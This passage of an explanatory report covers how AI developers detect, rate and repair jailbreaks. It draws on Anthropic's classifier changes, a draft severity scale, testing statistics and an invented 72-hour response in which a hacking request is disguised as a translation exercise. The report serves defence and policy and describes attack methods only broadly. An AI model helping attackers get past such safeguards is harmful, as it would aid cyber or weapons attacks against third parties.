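3. Anthropic produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new version would still "generally" flag harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more harmless questions.

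In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about interpreting a lab result or explaining a symptom were now much less likely to trigger a fallback. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little.

Anthropic didn't say what share of harmful requests the new classifier misses, and "generally" could mean almost anything from 80% to 99.9%. The drop in fallbacks doesn't show the miss rate either. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, two of them for harmful requests, and the new one caused 150 but missed both harmful requests, fallbacks would still fall by 85%. Anthropic may well have measured the misses privately, and it has a reason not to tell attackers exactly how often they would succeed.

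The method resembles the one Sharma and colleagues used to turn an unusable prototype into a practical filter. Their work went better for ordinary users than the July repair, but the slower pace may not be the main reason. The biology team was trying to loosen a classifier that blocked nearly everything, so large improvements were easy to make. The cybersecurity team had to close a gap in a classifier that many users already found too strict.

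### 1 September: looser rules for cybersecurity

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement, says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Elsewhere it describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets users have the model look for vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic was correct to block those requests under its old rules, so permitting them lowers the number of interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate.

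Fable 5.1 still hands several kinds of work to Anthropic's Opus models, including writing exploits and testing systems by trying to break in. Anthropic tested the new safeguards and commissioned outside organisations to test them too. It found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its draft scale, but this does not rule out less serious ones. As with biology, it did not publish how often the safeguards miss requests they should catch.

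The September improvement is hard to interpret without the July figure. Suppose the launch classifier intervened once in every ten Claude Code sessions. If the July version doubled that rate, a 60% cut would bring it down to 0.8 interventions per ten sessions, slightly better than at launch. If the July version tripled it, the same cut would leave 1.2, and users would still be worse off than on 9 June.

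The change supports the view that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had mostly got the model to find flaws, which Anthropic now allows, although the single demonstration of an attack would still be off limits. The change is weaker evidence that officials were wrong to worry in June, since Anthropic spent nearly three more months testing and refining its safeguards before making it. The company also had a commercial reason to relent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers and quotes a company founder whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them.

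## How could an AI developer respond fast without causing a second failure?

A developer can prepare most of an emergency response before anyone finds a jailbreak, then use the hours saved for testing. Evidence from software and AI supports the nine steps below, some more strongly than others. The table labels a step "tested in AI" if someone has measured it on a language model or its safeguards, "borrowed from software" if the evidence comes from software teams that already use it, and "only proposed" if people recommend it but have published no results.

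| Step | Status | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the severity | Only proposed | Anthropic's draft scale |
| Switch on a reversible stopgap prepared in advance | Borrowed from software | Apple's FaceTime switch and the Talos experiments |
| Search for variants | Tested in AI | Peng and colleagues' machine-written imitations of known attacks |
| Test harmful and harmless requests | Tested in AI | Cunningham and colleagues' month in shadow mode |
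| Release the repair in stages | Borrowed from software | Outages at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike after releases without stages |
| Name one person who can stop the release | Borrowed from software | Mozilla's release managers, and Knight Capital's lack of clear guidance |
| Give the stopgap an expiry date | Only proposed | Souppaya and Scarfone's advice to companies |
| Finish a lasting repair | Tested in AI | Anthropic's improved classifiers |
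| Publish a postmortem | Borrowed from software | Common practice, though nobody has measured whether it prevents repeats |

### Rating a jailbreak

A developer can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because there will always be another one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't cover how hard the remaining prompts are to find, so better safeguards are still worth building.

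In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
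| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another finding.

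A jailbreak's severity level can fall when it is recalculated later. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same answer gives an attacker nothing new and the level falls to CJS-0.

When a secret jailbreak goes viral, its discoverability score rises to the maximum, although the model's answers are no more dangerous than before. The team should therefore examine capability gain most closely, because a low score there can rule out an emergency.

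For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

#### Weaknesses of the scale

The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond other available tools, so one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity of jailbreaks of other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, describes a test of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers needed less than $300 per model to jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers can cheaply get the same help from Grok, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little, and a low severity score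 is accurate. But if every developer reasons this way, none has an urgent reason to strengthen its safeguards.

Developers also grade their own faults. Anthropic says weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report on Fable 5, so the capability gain would be low or zero. Anthropic may well be right, but it wrote the grading scale after that dispute, and the scale supports its position.

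*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity because they advertise how well their models resist attack. It calls for public grading rules, appeals to an independent expert, and published statistics on how often a company overrules that expert. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in outside testing, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

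The scale also doesn't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Many organisations made the same mistake with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. They used those ratings alone to decide what to patch first, and Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better than picking flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since told federal agencies to use a decision method based partly on whether attackers are exploiting a flaw.

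Finally, the scale covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help a team decide how urgently to correct a model that flatters people or praises Hitler.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which largely match Anthropic's axes. The proposal gives competitors a chance to agree on one scale, but the industry would still set the grading rules. OWASP, a non-profit for software security, is drafting a broader system called AIVSS that also covers other kinds of AI fault. A founding member of that project, who writes Resilient Cyber, thinks an independent body should maintain any jailbreak scale.

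### Preparing the stopgap

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, describes several stopgaps. Developers can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, turn off a capability, forbid a type of use, or shut the model down. The paper recommends keeping control over access to the model, having a team ready, and agreeing with business customers in advance that the developer may take these steps. Developers can easily neglect this agreement, but without it, a company that built its support desk on the model might learn about a restriction only when its own product stops working.

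A stopgap can be broad because it will be brief, but the team should know its side effects beforehand. For instance, the team can run the stricter classifier setting on stored conversations every month and record how many harmless requests fail. In an emergency, it can then choose between options whose side effects it has already measured. AI can also help software teams put stopgaps in place. *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation* (Geller, 2026) reports on a framework that gives organisations temporary protection while they test patches.

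When a stopgap reaches its expiry date, someone should either test the system without it and then remove it, or sign a short extension and give the reason. Removing it automatically would be dangerous because it may be hiding another bug, as Anthropic found when it removed an old workaround.

The person in charge needs the authority to stop a release without asking permission. Ideally, that person did not write the fix and won't have to defend it. The team should write down its stopping rules before it sees any results, because tired people under public pressure will find reasons to accept a result slightly over the limit.

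### How many tests are enough?

Even if 300 attack attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The team would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to bring that upper limit down to 0.1%.

Those attempts must also be varied. Suppose the team tries 60 disguises for a harmful request 50 times each, and none works. The team has made 3,000 attempts but sampled only 60 disguises, so up to about 5% of all disguises could still work, even if the 60 are a fair sample of what attackers will try. When time is short, adding new disguises is usually more useful than repeating old ones.

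Measuring false positives on harmless requests requires an even larger test. Suppose a new classifier doubles the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. In 1,000 harmless prompts, the team would expect two false positives instead of one. By chance, the old classifier would produce two or more about 26% of the time, and the new one would produce one or none about 41% of the time, so the team couldn't reliably tell them apart with a test of this size.

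If the new classifier doubled the false positive rate, the team would expect 40 false positives in 20,000 prompts instead of 20. It could decide in advance to stop at 30 or more. With this rule, the team would wrongly stop a classifier that was no worse than the old one about 2% of the time, and would catch a doubling about 96% of the time. It could also run both classifiers on the same prompts and read every request they classify differently.

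But if only 200 of the 20,000 prompts concern home networks, a rise in their false positive rate from 0.5% to 3% would add just five false positives. The team should therefore test a separate set of perhaps 2,000 prompts on the subjects closest to the jailbreak, where the same rise would increase the number of false positives from 10 to 60.

Public tests can supplement a developer's own checks on a fix. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that gives models credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. A developer could run something similar before and after a fix, but a test of common techniques may not include one that has only just started to spread.

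### An invented 72-hour response

Suppose a chatbot handles ten million requests a day. On Friday evening, someone posts a jailbreak that disguises requests for help with hacking as a translation exercise, and the post spreads quickly. The company already has a stopgap, 20,000 stored harmless prompts, and an incident lead who can stop any release.

| Hour | What the team learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
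| 2 | The jailbreak works in 14 of 20 attempts and helps with several kinds of attack. In one test, the model writes an attack that no other available model can write. | Rate it high. Use the stopgap, but keep the model online. |
| 4 | The stopgap sends even mildly suspicious cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, from which the jailbreak gets nothing useful in 300 attempts. Fallbacks for harmless requests rise from 0.1% to 1.2%. | Try it on 1% of traffic for 15 minutes, then switch it on for everyone. It expires at hour 72. |
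| 30 | A new classifier misses 9 of 3,000 disguised attacks. All nine use the same disguise, which the team tried 50 times. | Reject the classifier and retrain it. |
| 44 | The second version misses none of 3,000 attacks in 60 new disguises. | Go on to harmless requests. |
| 48 | It flags 26 of the 20,000 stored prompts, compared with 20 before. Among 2,000 questions about home networks, it flags 60, compared with 10 before. | Accept it for now, but send flagged requests to the weaker model instead of blocking them. |
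| 50 | An hour in shadow mode reveals no further problem. | Move 1% of traffic from the stopgap to the new classifier, then 10% at hour 55 and the rest at hour 60. |
| 72 | The original jailbreak still fails. A user has found a new wording, but it yields only information that any search engine can find. | Let the stopgap expire. Add the new wording to the work on the lasting repair. |

At hour 2, the decision depends mainly on the one attack that other models couldn't write. Without that attack, the capability gain would be zero, and the company could repair the classifier at its normal pace no matter how many people had seen the post. The company would have withdrawn the model if the jailbreak had been critical and the stopgap had failed.

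Trying the stopgap on 1% of traffic for 15 minutes covers only about 1,000 requests. That is enough to notice a crash, but the earlier tests on stored prompts give a much better estimate of false positives. The stopgap sends about 110,000 extra harmless requests a day to the weaker model. This is a nuisance over a weekend, but it would add up to about 40 million worse answers over a year, so the stopgap needs an expiry date.

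At hour 30, the classifier's overall miss rate is only 0.3%, but the successful disguise works 18% of the time. Once that disguise became public, attackers would all use it. The team has now trained the classifier on the old disguises, so it tests the second version on new ones.

At hour 48, the 26 false positives are below the stopping limit of 30, but those on networking questions are a real problem. Fallback makes the problem tolerable for a few weeks. The permanent fix might add many more harmless networking questions to the training data, much as Anthropic described harmless uses in more detail when it repaired its biology classifier.

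Each stage of the release lasts five hours. At 1% of traffic, a stage covers about 20,800 requests, roughly enough to detect a doubling of false positives. Everyone else keeps the stopgap. The company publishes a short notice on Monday and a full postmortem once the lasting repair is working. The postmortem covers the rejected classifier and the false positive rates before and after.

A real team might need longer to train and test a classifier, in which case it should extend the stopgap rather than cut back on testing.

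### What companies promise and laws require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies for managing the risks of their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve such policies and found many commitments too vague to show what a company would do or whether its planned response was adequate. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Companies may have revised their policies since, but a team still could not tell from a promise to respond "promptly" which tests it may skip.

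OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and includes a section on incident response. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which covers these safeguards, reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. This is a good example of a stop that engineers prepared and timed in advance, but it applies to research rather than to a chatbot with millions of users.

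Laws in California, New York and the European Union set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
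| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Duties in force since August 2025 | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's definition of a reportable incident includes deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely.

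These are deadlines for telling the authorities, and none of them sets a time limit for repairing the model. A viral jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone would usually not trigger them, so the company in the invented example would probably have nothing to report unless someone used the jailbreak to cause serious damage.

### Would a deadline for the repair help?

An outside deadline is most useful when a developer would otherwise do nothing. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the developers who do listen set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. They write that Google considers reporting programmes a poor fit for jailbreaks because repairs take long-term effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods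 can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

A deadline can do harm when the developer is already hurrying. Regulators can easily check when a fix was released and whether it stops the published jailbreak, but they can't easily see variants of the jailbreak that nobody tested or users who no longer get useful answers. A developer that will be judged only on what regulators can easily check has good reason to tighten a classifier and declare the problem solved. In June, the US government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which was enough time to withdraw Fable 5 but not to repair it.

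No published study compares the quality of AI fixes made with and without outside deadlines, so the size of either effect is unknown. A sensible rule would set separate deadlines, perhaps one day to acknowledge a severe report and apply a stopgap, and 30 days for a lasting repair with test results. The rule should allow an extension if the stopgap is still working.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. If it published only that number, a company that rushed out careless fixes could rank first. It should also publish how often someone gets past a fix within, say, 90 days, and how much the fix changed the false positive rate.

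### Where the process could fail

A staged rollout protects third parties less well in AI than in ordinary software. A software patch protects each machine that has it, but a jailbreak endangers people who may never use the chatbot, and an attacker can open new accounts until one falls in the group without the fix. In the example, the developer therefore releases the stopgap to everyone within hours and rolls out only its replacement slowly. If a developer has no adequate stopgap and attackers are already causing serious harm, it should shorten the stages to minutes or withdraw the model.

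Attackers will also keep looking for ways around the stopgap while the team tests, since they can see what it blocks. The team therefore has to keep reading flagged conversations and adding new attacks to its tests. It also needs a fixed cut-off for adding them, such as hour 40 in the example, or it will never release anything. Attacks found later can wait for the next version unless one is as severe as the original.

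The weaker or older model that receives flagged requests may be easier to jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against each of 54 models. For help with chemical weapons, its November 2026 reports give 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, so even new models can differ fourfold. Suppose attempts succeed 1.5% of the time against the main model and 6% against its substitute. The substitute is safer only if its harmful answers are, on average, less than a quarter as dangerous. A much less capable model could easily meet that condition, but the team should test it with the actual jailbreak, as it did at hour 4.

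Small developers may have no staff available outside working hours. Many build on a larger company's model and can rely on that company's fix, provided it tells them what has changed. Those that run their own models can start with a tested switch, a stored set of harmless prompts, and one person on call with authority to use the switch. FAR.AI's leaderboard has a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use. However, a defence that suits a large company may still cost too much for a small one.

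Sharing flaw reports and attack data would reduce the work further. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a standard report for AI flaws and a centre that passes each report to every affected developer. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a group of universities released an early tool of this kind, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. It sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. The proposed centre could also host attack data for training classifiers, so that a small company would not have to invent all its own examples during an emergency.
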